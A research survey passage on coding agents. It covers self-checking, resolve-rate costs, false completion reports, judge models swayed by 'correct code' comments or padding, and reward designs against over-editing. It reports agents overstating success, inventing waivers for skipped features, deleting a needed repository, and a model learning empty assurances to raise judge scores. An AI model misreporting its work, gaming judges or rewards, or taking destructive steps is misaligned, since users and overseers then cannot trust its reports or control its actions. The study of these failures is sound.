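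Review by a separate model produced similar gains at almost no additional cost. The reviewer was a cheap model that could run its own tests but couldn't change the work. On one Terminal-Bench task, MiniMax M2.5 wrote a search pattern for a log file, and the pattern passed the agent's own tests. The reviewer then tried a line where the date came before the IP address, and the pattern missed it. MiniMax corrected the pattern and passed the task.

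Extra checking can also break a working solution. On another Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.7-Max was told to verify its work. It deleted a repository to prepare for another test, which removed a script the task required. It tried to rebuild what it had deleted but still failed. The same model passed without the instruction.

### Whether longer runs pass more often

In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,500 trajectories from five combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified. In each combination, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones, though their lengths overlapped considerably. Harder tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures, so this doesn't show that the extra steps did harm.

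In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found that the relationship between run length and success reverses depending on whether the analysis controls for the agent or for task difficulty. The agents' behavior predicted success more consistently. Agents that read the relevant code before editing and put more effort into validation succeeded more often. These habits hardly changed with task complexity, which suggests that agents don't save their checks for the tasks that need them most.

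Comparing one model in two harnesses removes some of the differences between agents. In the data from Shu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 78.4% of tasks in Codex, with a median of 41 tool calls, and 64.2% in OpenCode, with 22. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.4% in Claude Code, with 25 tool calls, and 71.4% in OpenCode, with 16.5. The harness with more tool calls scored higher both times, but the harnesses also differ in their prompts and tools, and many of the extra calls may have been for reading or editing code rather than checking it.

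The same data show no clear benefit from a last check before submission. On Verified, 63.2% of successful runs and 58.2% of failed runs ended without a recognised test command after the final edit. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, runs without such a check failed slightly more often. The program that looked for these commands found a passing check in under 3% of all runs on Verified, so it probably missed many informal checks.

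### The cost of an additional solved task

The resolve rate gives a solved task the same credit regardless of how many steps it took or how much it cost. In an example from Shu and colleagues, Claude Code solved a pytest task in 10 steps and OpenCode took 49, though they used different models. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) found a cost difference between the two agents when both ran Kimi K3. The model solved 49.7% of the tasks in OpenCode for less than the benchmark's average of $1.59 per task, and nearly as many in Claude Code for more than that average.

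The prompt experiment gives a rough estimate of how many input tokens agent-written tests use per additional solved task. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking used about 0.56 million input tokens per solved task. Under the original prompt, it used 1.05 million per solved task, and it solved 13 more tasks with an additional 164 million input tokens. If the ban on tests caused that entire difference in solved tasks, each additional success took 12.6 million input tokens, about 22 times Kimi's average under the ban. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 11.6 million, about 16 times its average under the ban.

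These estimates of tokens per additional success are very uncertain because the estimated losses are. If Kimi's true loss was 32 tasks, the limit of its interval, each additional success took about 5.1 million tokens. If there was no true loss, the additional tokens had no effect on the score. A user might pay for 12 million more tokens to fix an important bug, but probably not to fix each of hundreds of minor ones.

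Checking raises the resolve rate when it leads to a repair, as the gains from TestPrune and from separate reviewers show. Checking that changes nothing, like most of the repeated tests in the silent-fork experiments, doesn't affect the rate. It isn't yet clear which case is more common for the test files that agents write on their own initiative. In either case, the tokens and time used for checking don't affect the score unless the agent runs out of them. A team that tunes its agent only for the resolve rate therefore has a reason to keep any check that occasionally helps, even if it uses a lot of tokens or time, and little reason to remove one that never helps.

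## Completion reports and the graders that read them

When a coding agent finishes, it usually reports what it changed, which checks it ran and whether the task is complete. Other graders see this report, but SWE-bench's grader never receives it and ignores the agent's own tests, so the resolve rate can't directly reward the agent for providing evidence that it completed the task.

The user who set the task reads the report and decides whether to accept the work. Companies also pay human raters to compare answers and train models on the raters' choices. A language model can judge answers in the raters' place, and some benchmarks use one to score code quality. A reward model can score candidate patches so that a program keeps the highest-scoring one. According to *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), coding systems increasingly rely on judge models to rank patches and give agents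 feedback.

These graders would favour over-elaborate agents if a confident report or many visible checks raised a patch's grade without making the patch better. That can happen only if completion evidence is often misleading and graders credit it anyway. There is good evidence that agents' reports are often wrong. There are fewer controlled tests of what graders credit, and the ones described here cover language-model judges rather than people.

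### How often the reports are wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents in public repositories. They started from 1,221 passages that other researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a claim only if the user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. Two researchers independently sorted the 339 claims for which the records showed what was wrong by type of error.

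| Type of error | Claims | Share of the 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observation, such as a wrong count or check result | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, component or version | 28 | 8.3% |

Some claims have more than one type of error. The 69.3% is a share of errors, not of reports, and it covers only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users may notice a false claim of success more readily than a wrong explanation.

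In one case, a user wanted an agent to update an existing pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to the main repository. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode. It tested the plugin's startup in isolation, with a mock client in place of OpenCode's real services, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

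The checks in both cases were real and passed, but the agents drew the wrong conclusions from them. A grader that only counted passing checks would therefore have approved both reports.

To estimate how common such errors are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and obtained 435 usable reports, at most one per session. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. The rate per claim is lower. Their published accuracy figures for an automatic detector, described below, imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in its test set, or roughly a fifth, were unfaithful.

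These rates include claims that went beyond the agent's evidence but might still have been true. But the researchers couldn't settle some claims and didn't count those as errors. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is weaker than two independent readings. The developers had also volunteered to log their sessions, so they may not be typical.

Users don't reward a false report once they catch it. After a user challenged a report, the median case took three more user messages and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though some were probably annoyed by the broken software rather than the report. But if a user never notices the error, a company that treats acceptance as a sign of good work would count the false report as a success.

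### Passing tests that miss unfinished features

A large test suite can also make unfinished work look complete. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), Shafique, Miller and Heymann had Claude Code write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their manuals. Separate agents listed the required features, designed each program, wrote it and audited it. The researchers then tested whether random input made the programs crash or hang. The new versions were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so.

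The agents' progress reports were much less reliable than the programs. Agents declared features complete when they had written only part of the code or a placeholder. They also skipped some features, saying that someone had waived them, though the plan contained no waiver and the human operator had not given one.

The new version of `less`, a program for viewing text files, accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. The fault remained after four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option, not that the option did anything.

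The new version of `make`, which builds software from source code, passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages with it. Adding the missing features took about another week.

Shafique and colleagues describe these problems but don't count how often the agents' claims were false. Their study does show why a large number of passing tests is a poor measure of completeness. The agents derived their tests from the same manuals as the code, so a feature they had misunderstood or half-built could get an equally shallow test. On Terminal-Bench, too, passing an agent's own checks was weak evidence that a solution was correct.

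### Judges' reactions to comments and unused code

Researchers can test whether a grader responds to appearance by changing how a program looks without changing what it does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, using human-written solutions to programming-contest problems. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each. They asked language models whether each solution was correct, both before and after the changes.

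One change was to add the comment "correct code" at the top of a solution. Every judge in the table below then approved more of the correct Python solutions and more of the incorrect ones.

| Judge | Correct solutions approved, before and after | Incorrect solutions approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7%, 92.2% | 36.9%, 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7%, 88.1% | 36.5%, 48.2% |
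| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2%, 82.8% | 19.3%, 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0%, 83.3% | 16.5%, 41.9% |

The comment is an unsupported claim of success, so this is the closest of their tests to a false completion report.

The researchers also inserted complete functions that the program never calls. A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges. They then tested one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on Python solutions with more unused functions added. Eight unused functions made the correct solutions about six times as long. The judge's approval rate rose from 79.7% to 89.3% for correct solutions and from 36.5% to 53.4% for incorrect ones.

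The padding therefore helped incorrect solutions more than correct ones, by about 17 points compared with about 10. If a program used this judge to filter an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions, padding would lower the share of approved solutions that were correct from 69% to 63%. Moon and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding gave only partial protection. The "correct code" comment still raised approval of incorrect solutions by 6.7 points, down from 11.7. The judge also approved fewer of the unmodified correct solutions, 63.8% instead of 79.7%.

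### Judges' reactions to descriptions of an answer

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite effect for length when they described an answer as long without making it longer. They used 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks, one correct and one incorrect, and asked judges to pick the better one. They left the answers unchanged but added a short description of each. Judges saw every pair in both orders, with the description being tested always attached to the first answer.

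The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, chose the first answer on code-generation tasks. The percentages are calculated from its published accuracy with the answers in each order.

| Description of the first answer | Description of the second answer | First answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58% |
| Confident, constructive tone | Hesitant, somewhat negative tone | 92% |
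| Refined revision | Unrefined draft | 85% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Conclusion only | 71% |
| Extended and highly detailed | Concise and to the point | 29% |

A judge that ignored the descriptions would have stayed at 58%. This one strongly favoured an answer described as confident or refined, and avoided one described as long. However, calling the second answer "concise and to the point" praises it, so the last row may reflect that praise as much as a dislike of length. This judge was also only told that the answer was long, whereas Moon and colleagues' judge received code that was actually longer, with no comment on its length.

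Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT judge, whose accuracy on code generation falls from 79.98% to 70.04% when the correct answer has the "extended" description. These figures are hard to accept as a separate measurement, because the GPT judge's overall score on code generation is exactly 12.48 points above that of another judge, Qwen3-4B, in all twelve conditions. The difference is also constant on the other two kinds of task, at 8.50 and 19.03 points. Two judges tested separately would almost never differ by the same amount every time, so the GPT results add no independent support, and the paper's other results need replication.

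The two experiments suggest that judges give credit for claims of quality. Their results on length conflict, and neither experiment used human raters, patches from coding agents, or a reward model trained to rank patches. Moon and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer text answers tended to get better evaluations, but extending that result to people who rate coding agents is an inference.

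Confident wording has limits too. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on a chat benchmark in which a fixed persuasive reply, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons. But they also cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what a software environment will return. In training, it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge but not its accuracy. This shows that training against a judge can produce empty claims of success, though the model was simulating an environment rather than writing code.

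### Verification evidence in real pull requests

In real repositories, agents' pull requests include some kinds of visible evidence more often than human ones do. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) matched 1,454 pull requests by agents with human ones from the same repositories, created within 90 days of each other and as close in size as they could find. Of the agents' pull requests, 32.5% included tests, compared with 23.7% of the human ones, and 29.7% linked to an issue, compared with 11.6%.

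Dautovi and Wu then tried to measure whether the evidence suited the change. Their program checks whether four kinds of work each have the matching kind of evidence. A language model judges whether a stated requirement has evidence of acceptance, whether a change to the whole system has an end-to-end test, and whether a changed interface has an integration test. A fixed rule decides whether changed program logic has a unit test. The rule uses only the changed files and the names of existing tests, so the wording of a pull request can't affect its result.

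Agents scored higher on all four matches. They led by 16.3 to 18.0 percentage points on the matches judged by the language model, but by only 6.1 on the one decided by the rule. After the researchers adjusted for issue links, included tests and size, agents still led by 6.8 to 10.8 points on the matches judged by the language model. On the rule-based match, they were 1.2 points behind, with an interval from 3.9 behind to 2.4 ahead.

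The researchers conclude that the language model's verdicts partly reflect how a pull request is presented. That is plausible, but the rule and the model assess different kinds of evidence, and agents may really do better on the kinds the model judged.

The language model was also too unreliable to settle the matter. Two people labelled 25 of the pull requests, then resolved their disagreements with one of the researchers. The model agreed with the final labels 4% to 60% of the time, depending on how agreement was measured, which was below the researchers' 80% minimum. On identical reruns, 25% of its verdicts changed. The model wrote in 77 explanations that a pull request added no test, but in 21 of those cases the patch contained a test file.

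The two people hardly agreed with each other either. Their kappa was 0.154, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The question itself may therefore be part of the problem, since an automatic judge has no clear standard to match if people can't agree on what counts as adequate evidence.

### What a reviewer can check

Despite these problems, completion evidence usually helps a reviewer. Without it, the reviewer has to work out what a patch is meant to do and which cases the agent has tried. A report at least gives the reviewer specific claims to check. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A reviewer could have quickly found that error by checking the project's history.

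A reproducible test is more useful than a claim because a reviewer can run it without trusting the agent. The best tests fail on the old code and pass on the new. They also have to exercise the behaviour in question, as the tests for `less` show. Many agents' tests do, as Goel and colleagues found by planting bugs in the patched code. Such tests justify the lines they add to the patch.

An agent can also make its report more useful without doing more work. For the OpenCode plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the 19-millisecond result, naming the mock client and adding that startup in OpenCode has not been checked. The user would then have known what to try next.

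Graders that read the trajectory as well as the report can catch many false claims. The researchers built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the agent's recorded actions. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of those it flagged were unfaithful.

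Training agents against such a detector could give them a new reason to check too much. In one report, an agent wrote that `npm install` had created a file, which is a normal effect of that command. The detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. An agent could avoid the flag by running one more command to confirm what it already had good reason to believe. It could also leave the claim out, and Yang and colleagues warn that a reward for avoiding false claims favours omission. They propose scoring three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting.

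## What training on unit tests does to the size of edits

Companies and researchers often train coding models on whether the tests pass, which is a simpler signal than a judge's opinion. Experiments on small open models suggest that this makes repairs less precise. Adding a second term to the reward can restore most of the lost precision with little or no drop in pass rate. These experiments are much weaker evidence about the large agents at the top of the leaderboards.

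### How group-relative training works

All the reinforcement-learning experiments below build on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual form of the group-relative training described earlier. With a test-only reward, an answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. GRPO then compares several answers to the same task and gives each one a score called its advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

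The update raises the probability of every token in an answer if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a program has a bug that can be fixed by changing one line. A model writes six answers, and three pass the tests. The passing answers change 1, 3 and 30 lines. Each passing answer gets a reward of 1 and each failing answer gets 0, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each passing answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and each failing answer has an advantage of −1. The update reinforces the 29 unnecessary lines in the longest answer as strongly as the line that fixed the bug.

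This doesn't necessarily make edits longer, because the update reinforces passing short edits just as much. Edit size shifts systematically if it is correlated with passing. If one of three short edits passes and two of three long ones do, the advantages add up to −1 for the short edits and +1 for the long ones, so the model moves towards long edits. If short edits pass more often, it moves towards short ones.

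When all six answers in a group pass, or all six fail, every advantage is zero. A model that reliably solves a task with bloated edits therefore gets no correction from that task. When *PreciseCoder* applied a test-only reward to the answers from one of its training runs, 65% of the groups gave no training signal.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of generated code, cites evidence that the GRPO formula itself artificially lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones. But those answers include the model's reasoning, and Kadam knows of no study that directly measures whether wordier reasoning leads to wordier code.

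### Edits under a test-only reward

*PreciseCoder* tested the effect on Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The training tasks used 5,274 short Python programs with synthetic single-line bugs. The model received a description of the problem and the buggy program, and wrote out a corrected version. The prompt included an instruction to make minimal edits, but not the tests.

As the 4B model trained on test results alone, the size of its average edit at first rose and fell with its pass rate. Once the pass rate began to level off, the average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines.

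The researchers then used 1,205 new buggy programs and 1,512 correct ones to compare each model before and after this training. Edit precision is the share of edited lines that were needed to repair the fault.

| Before → after test-only training | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs repaired | 36.5% → 55.1% | 41.2% → 63.9% | 72.9% → 76.3% |
| Edit precision | 35.8% → 30.0% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 49.8% → 43.2% |
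| Lines edited per buggy program | 15.3 → 13.8 | 13.7 → 11.9 | 7.4 → 7.9 |
| Correct programs left unchanged | 30.6% → 19.3% | 36.6% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 26.9% |
| Correct programs broken | 19.3% → 17.8% | 18.7% → 11.4% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

Edit precision fell at all three model sizes. The averages understate the fall at 4B and 9B, because an edit that repairs nothing scores zero and those two models repaired more faults after training. Dividing average precision by the share of faults repaired gives a rough estimate of precision for successful repairs alone. That estimate fell from 74% to 50% at 4B, from 83% to 61% at 9B and from 67% to 61% at 27B.

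On new tasks, however, the trained 4B and 9B models edited slightly fewer lines than before training. Training may have reduced the number of failed attempts that rewrote the whole program while adding needless lines to successful repairs. The training curve is also hard to compare with these figures because the 4B model's average edit on new tasks was 15.3 lines before training, whereas the reported growth started at 3.94 lines. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

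In the untrained 4B and 9B models, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 averaged over the training tasks. This should have pushed the models slightly towards shorter edits. The relationship may have changed during training, but these correlations are more consistent with a reward unaffected by excess than with one that favours it. The 4B model was already changing about 15 lines to repair single-line bugs before this training began, so the paper goes too far in calling test-only rewards the root cause of over-editing.

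The prompt labelled each correct program "Buggy code", so a model had to disregard the label to leave the program unchanged. When the researchers instead asked the models to check for a bug first and return the code unchanged if they found none, the untrained 4B model left 68.3% of the correct programs alone, while the version trained only on tests left 51.4% alone. The untrained model also left more programs alone at 9B (71.0% against 51.5%) and 27B (75.5% against 67.9%), so obedience to the label doesn't explain the difference.

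Ke, Zhang and colleagues found a stronger effect in an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (*QiMeng-PRepair*, 2026). They trained it to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, then measured how often an attempt passed the tests and how often it passed without editing more lines than the reference fix.

| Language | Training reward | Passes | Passes with an edit no larger than the reference |
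|---|---|---|---|
| Python | No training | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Python | Tests only | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Python | Tests and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| Verilog | No training | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Verilog | Tests only | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Verilog | Tests and edit size | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training on tests alone reduced the share of passing Verilog repairs that were no larger than the reference from 64% to 12%. The effect may be stronger than in *PreciseCoder* because the usual Verilog prompt apparently didn't ask for minimal edits. Ke and colleagues tried that instruction as an alternative to training.

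Rewriting can also introduce errors, as one of their examples shows. A function was supposed to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, but the buggy version rounded positive halves down and negative halves up. The model trained on tests and edit size fixed this by swapping the two rounding operations, which changed two lines. The model trained only on tests rewrote the function, and its version rounded −14.5 to −14 instead of −15 and no longer handled an empty string.

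### Subtracting a penalty for edit size

Ke and colleagues call their alternative Edit-Aware GRPO, or EA-GRPO. A failing answer gets a reward of 0. A passing answer gets

reward = 1 − T · β · σ(z),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the edit is larger than the average passing edit in its group. The function σ squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. T is a switch that turns the penalty on only when at least a share α of the group passes. This lets the model concentrate on finding a repair for the harder tasks first.

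The main results use α = 0.8 and β = 0.05. In the group of six with three passes, the penalty is off, so the 1-line and 30-line repairs both still get +1. With five passes, the penalty is on, but it changes a passing reward by at most 0.05, which is small compared with the gap between passing and failing. With six passes, the rewards differ only in edit size, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies those differences, so even a weak penalty has its full effect.

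A heavier penalty lowered the pass rate. On the Python tasks, raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 cut it from 91.2% to 88.8%. With β at 0.2 and the penalty switched on at a lower threshold (α = 0.5), the pass rate fell to 85.1%, below the untrained model's 86.3%.

EA-GRPO can lower pass rates at its standard setting too. The smaller 3B model passed 79.1% of Python attempts with EA-GRPO and 80.5% with a test-only reward. When it had ten attempts at each task, the chance that at least one passed was 81.1% with EA-GRPO, 88.4% with the test-only reward and 86.5% before training. EA-GRPO apparently made the model's attempts more alike, so further attempts helped less.

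Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, penalised size more directly. They measured the distance between two programs as the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. The excess e is the distance from the buggy program to the model's repair, minus the distance to the reference repair. A failing answer gets −0.2, and a passing answer gets

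reward = 0.1 − e.

A passing answer therefore earns less than a failing one if its excess is above 0.3. Even so, the size term did not lower the pass rate. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,141 programs with injected bugs and tested it on 400 programs with kinds of bug it had not seen in training. With a reward for correctness alone, its pass rate was 73.5% and its average excess was 0.189. With the size term added, the pass rate was 78.2% and the average excess was 0.050.

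Part of the reason may be how the researchers made the bugs. They damaged a few small pieces of correct programs, so the shortest repair was also the right one, and a preference for short edits led the model to it. Rewarding small edits alone produced a pass rate of 77.5%, which the researchers attribute largely to the way they made the bugs. The 4.7-point gain from the size term is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 3 points if the two sets of results are independent.

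The preference for small edits carried over to real bugs in another language. On human-written Java bugs confined to one function, the trained 4B model edited 35.3 tokens on average, compared with 51.9 before training, and solved 7.0% of the tasks, compared with 7.4%. These models repair too few real bugs to show whether making smaller edits lowers the success rate on harder tasks.

### Rewarding only the lines that repair a fault

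A size penalty treats a needed line and a needless one alike. The *PreciseCoder* researchers wanted a reward that separates them. Their method takes the reference repair, which may fix several faults, and replaces its fix for one fault with the model's edit at that place. If the program still passes the tests, the model gets credit for that fault. The method then computes

recall = faults repaired ÷ all faults

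precision = Σ min(eᵢ, sᵢ + ε) ÷ lines edited.

The sum runs over the repaired faults. For fault i, eᵢ is the smallest number of the model's edited lines that still repairs it, sᵢ is the number of lines in the reference fix, and ε allows a few extra. Recall and precision combine into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A program that passes all the tests gets a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 · precision ÷ (1 + precision). In the group of six, the 1-line repair has a precision of 1 and an F1 of 1. The 3-line repair has a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5, and the 30-line repair has a precision of 1/30 and an F1 of about 0.06. If the failing answers repaired nothing, their F1 is 0.

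The final advantage is two-thirds test result and one-third F1, each standardized within the group. The table shows this weighted sum for the six answers, before a last rescaling that keeps their order.

| Answer | Test-only advantage | Advantage with F1 added |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, 1 line edited | +1 | +1.32 |
| Passes, 3 lines edited | +1 | +0.88 |
| Passes, 30 lines edited | +1 | +0.49 |
| Fails (three answers) | −1 | −0.90 |

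The 30-line repair still gets a positive score, but the 1-line repair gets a much larger one. The test result has a weight of two-thirds and the F1 score a weight of one-third, so a passing answer always beats a failing one in a group of six. After standardizing, the test results of a pass and a failure differ by at least 2, which is 1.33 after weighting. Two F1 scores differ by at most √12, or about 3.46, which is only 1.15 after weighting. By contrast, under the reward that Zhu and colleagues used, a very long repair could score below a failure.

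F1 also gives a signal in groups where the test result gives none. When all six answers pass, it ranks them by precision. When all six fail, it gives partial credit to an answer that repaired one fault out of two.

The *PreciseCoder* experiments compared this reward with EA-GRPO and a test-only reward on the same 1,205 tasks. They also included a refiner, a separate model that shortens a finished repair.

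| Method | 4B: pass rate, lines edited | 9B: pass rate, lines edited | 27B: pass rate, lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.5%, 15.3 | 41.2%, 13.7 | 72.9%, 7.4 |
| Tests only | 55.1%, 13.8 | 63.9%, 11.9 | 76.3%, 7.9 |
| EA-GRPO | 53.3%, 3.7 | 59.3%, 3.5 | 77.3%, 2.7 |
| Refiner | 38.1%, 2.9 | 47.6%, 2.7 | not reported |
| Tests and F1 | 55.3%, 3.0 | 62.5%, 3.0 | 79.3%, 2.6 |

With F1 in the reward, models edited about 3 lines per task and passed about as often as with tests alone, while edit precision was 26 to 36 points higher. EA-GRPO also cut edits to about 3 lines, but its pass rate was 1.8 points below the test-only figure at 4B, 4.6 points below at 9B, and a point above at 27B. The paper concludes that optimizing for edit size reduces correctness, but its 27B result doesn't show this. The F1 results for the 4B and 9B models are averages of three runs, with standard deviations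 of 0.9 and 1.9 points, so the smaller gaps could be noise.

The refiner is much better than it looks, because it shortened repairs from the untrained model and the fair comparison is therefore with the first row. Against that row, it raised the pass rate by 1.6 points at 4B and 6.4 points at 9B.

Including F1 slightly lowers the pass rate in some versions. In ordinary GRPO at 4B, raising its weight from zero to one-sixth increased edit precision from 33.4% to 63.6% but lowered the pass rate by 2.9 points. Larger weights changed little. Without the rule that sets recall to 1 for passing programs, the pass rate was 52.2% instead of 55.3%.

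The reward requires a reference repair for every training task, and the extra test runs lengthen training by about 5% to 7%. Merged pull requests could supply the references for tasks like those in SWE-bench, but an agent that correctly fixed a bug in a different place from the developer could lose credit.

### Learning from examples of short repairs

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers instead of learning from rewards. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on minimal repairs, and it passed 93.2% of new programs with the kinds of bug it had trained on, but only 45.8% of those with other kinds. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. When the model was trained with the size-penalised reward instead, it scored 33.2%, about the same as before training.

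Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. When the pairs favoured the shortest passing repair over the longest, the model passed about as many programs with unfamiliar bugs (78.7%) as it did with the size-penalised reward, but its average excess was 0.092 rather than 0.050.

Luo and colleagues, whose refiner shortened patches from four SWE-bench systems, also had problems with fine-tuning on examples. To create training pairs, they had a language model add needless helpers, special cases and comments to concise developer patches. The refiner learned to recover the original patches, and its training data also included some patches that it should leave unchanged.

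The four systems solved an average of 325 tasks before refinement. After a refiner trained only with supervised fine-tuning shortened their patches, they solved 276. They solved 293 when the refiner was the same base model with a prompt and no training, so fine-tuning had taught it to cut too much. Adding DPO brought the average to 332.

Luo and colleagues say DPO taught the model restraint by contrasting good patches with the model's own over-aggressive cuts. That doesn't quite match their description of the data, in which the rejected patches were the ones longer than the developer's. The preferred patches may have helped simply because they were complete, working fixes.

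They also gave the four systems' tasks to a model trained with EA-GRPO. It wrote new patches from the same context instead of shortening the existing ones, and each system's total fell by 49 to 102 tasks. These losses are weak evidence about size penalties, because a small model trained on single functions was replacing patches from much stronger systems.

### Side effects of rewarding quality

A model can also satisfy a quality measure without writing better code. Kadam finds that optimizing a single automated quality signal invites gaming. Some fixes satisfied a static analyzer, a program that flags problems without running the code, but not human reviewers. Some models learned through reinforcement learning to produce trivial code. An empty function, for instance, triggers few warnings, so a reward for avoiding warnings favours it unless the code also has to work.

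A model can maximize a reward for small edits just as easily, by returning the buggy program unchanged. EA-GRPO and the reward that Zhu and colleagues used prevent this by scoring edit size only for answers that pass the tests. F1 prevents it by giving a score of zero to any edit that repairs nothing.

Adding more quality measures doesn't always help. Zhu and colleagues penalised both edit size and cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches and nested code. The repairs added more complexity on average (0.769) than when the reward was for correctness alone (0.677) or when only size was penalised (0.185). They suspect that the measure is too coarse for small repairs.

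Training for smaller edits can also make a model reason for longer before it edits. On correct programs, the 9B model trained with F1 averaged 16,336 reasoning tokens, compared with 9,234 before training, and reached the token limit 99% of the time. It repeatedly proposed bugs and rejected them. When it stopped early, it left only 14% of the programs unchanged, compared with 52% when it ran out of tokens. Much of its restraint therefore came from failing to settle on a bug within the limit. The test-only model reasoned for almost as long (15,868 tokens) and left fewer programs unchanged. The 4B model with F1 returned an empty answer for 6.7% of the correct programs because its reasoning left no tokens for one.

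The studies in Kadam's review would often miss side effects like these, because only 70 of the 628 measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they were trying to improve. Of the results where a technique improved its target, nearly three in ten came without any report on correctness.

Kadam also reran ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls, and compared them with a simple method that samples several programs and keeps the one an automatic ranker scores highest. Fine-tuning clearly beat this method only on the number of warnings from an analyzer. A reward for small edits could have the same weakness, so its results need checking with measures not used in training. Zhu and colleagues checked their distance measure this way by having three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of passing repairs. When a majority agreed on which repair was easier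 to review, they chose the one with the smaller excess 94.8% of the time.

### From small models to commercial agents

These training experiments used open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on short programs with artificial bugs. Unnecessary edits are easy to measure when the fault is one line in a short program, but a SWE-bench agent has to search a repository, and the issue it is given may have several reasonable fixes.

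*PreciseCoder* gives some evidence from real issues. It ran its trained models in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and measured how much longer their successful patches were than the developers'.

| Model | Training | Resolve rate | Extra lines changed, relative to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | Tests only | 28.1% | +58% |
| 9B | EA-GRPO | 27.1% | +37% |
| 9B | Tests and F1 | 32.7% | +29% |
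| 27B | No training | 67.9% | +62% |
| 27B | Tests only | 69.5% | +47% |
| 27B | Tests and F1 | 70.8% | +42% |

At 27B, training on tests alone made patches shorter relative to the developers', the opposite of what the paper's diagnosis would suggest. Each model solved a somewhat different set of tasks, which could account for part of the change. The models had also trained only on small synthetic bugs, so the table shows how that training carried over to repository tasks, not what happens when a model trains on those tasks directly with a test reward, as an agent built for SWE-bench might.

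Commercial models make needless edits on small bugs. On the *PreciseCoder* test programs, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher pass rate than the 27B model trained with F1 (86.1% compared with 79.3%) but lower edit precision (61.5% compared with 79.2%). In an example from Zhu and colleagues, changing one line repairs a function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly to validate and clean up the input. Both versions pass the same five tests. Among the models that passed on every attempt at this function, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

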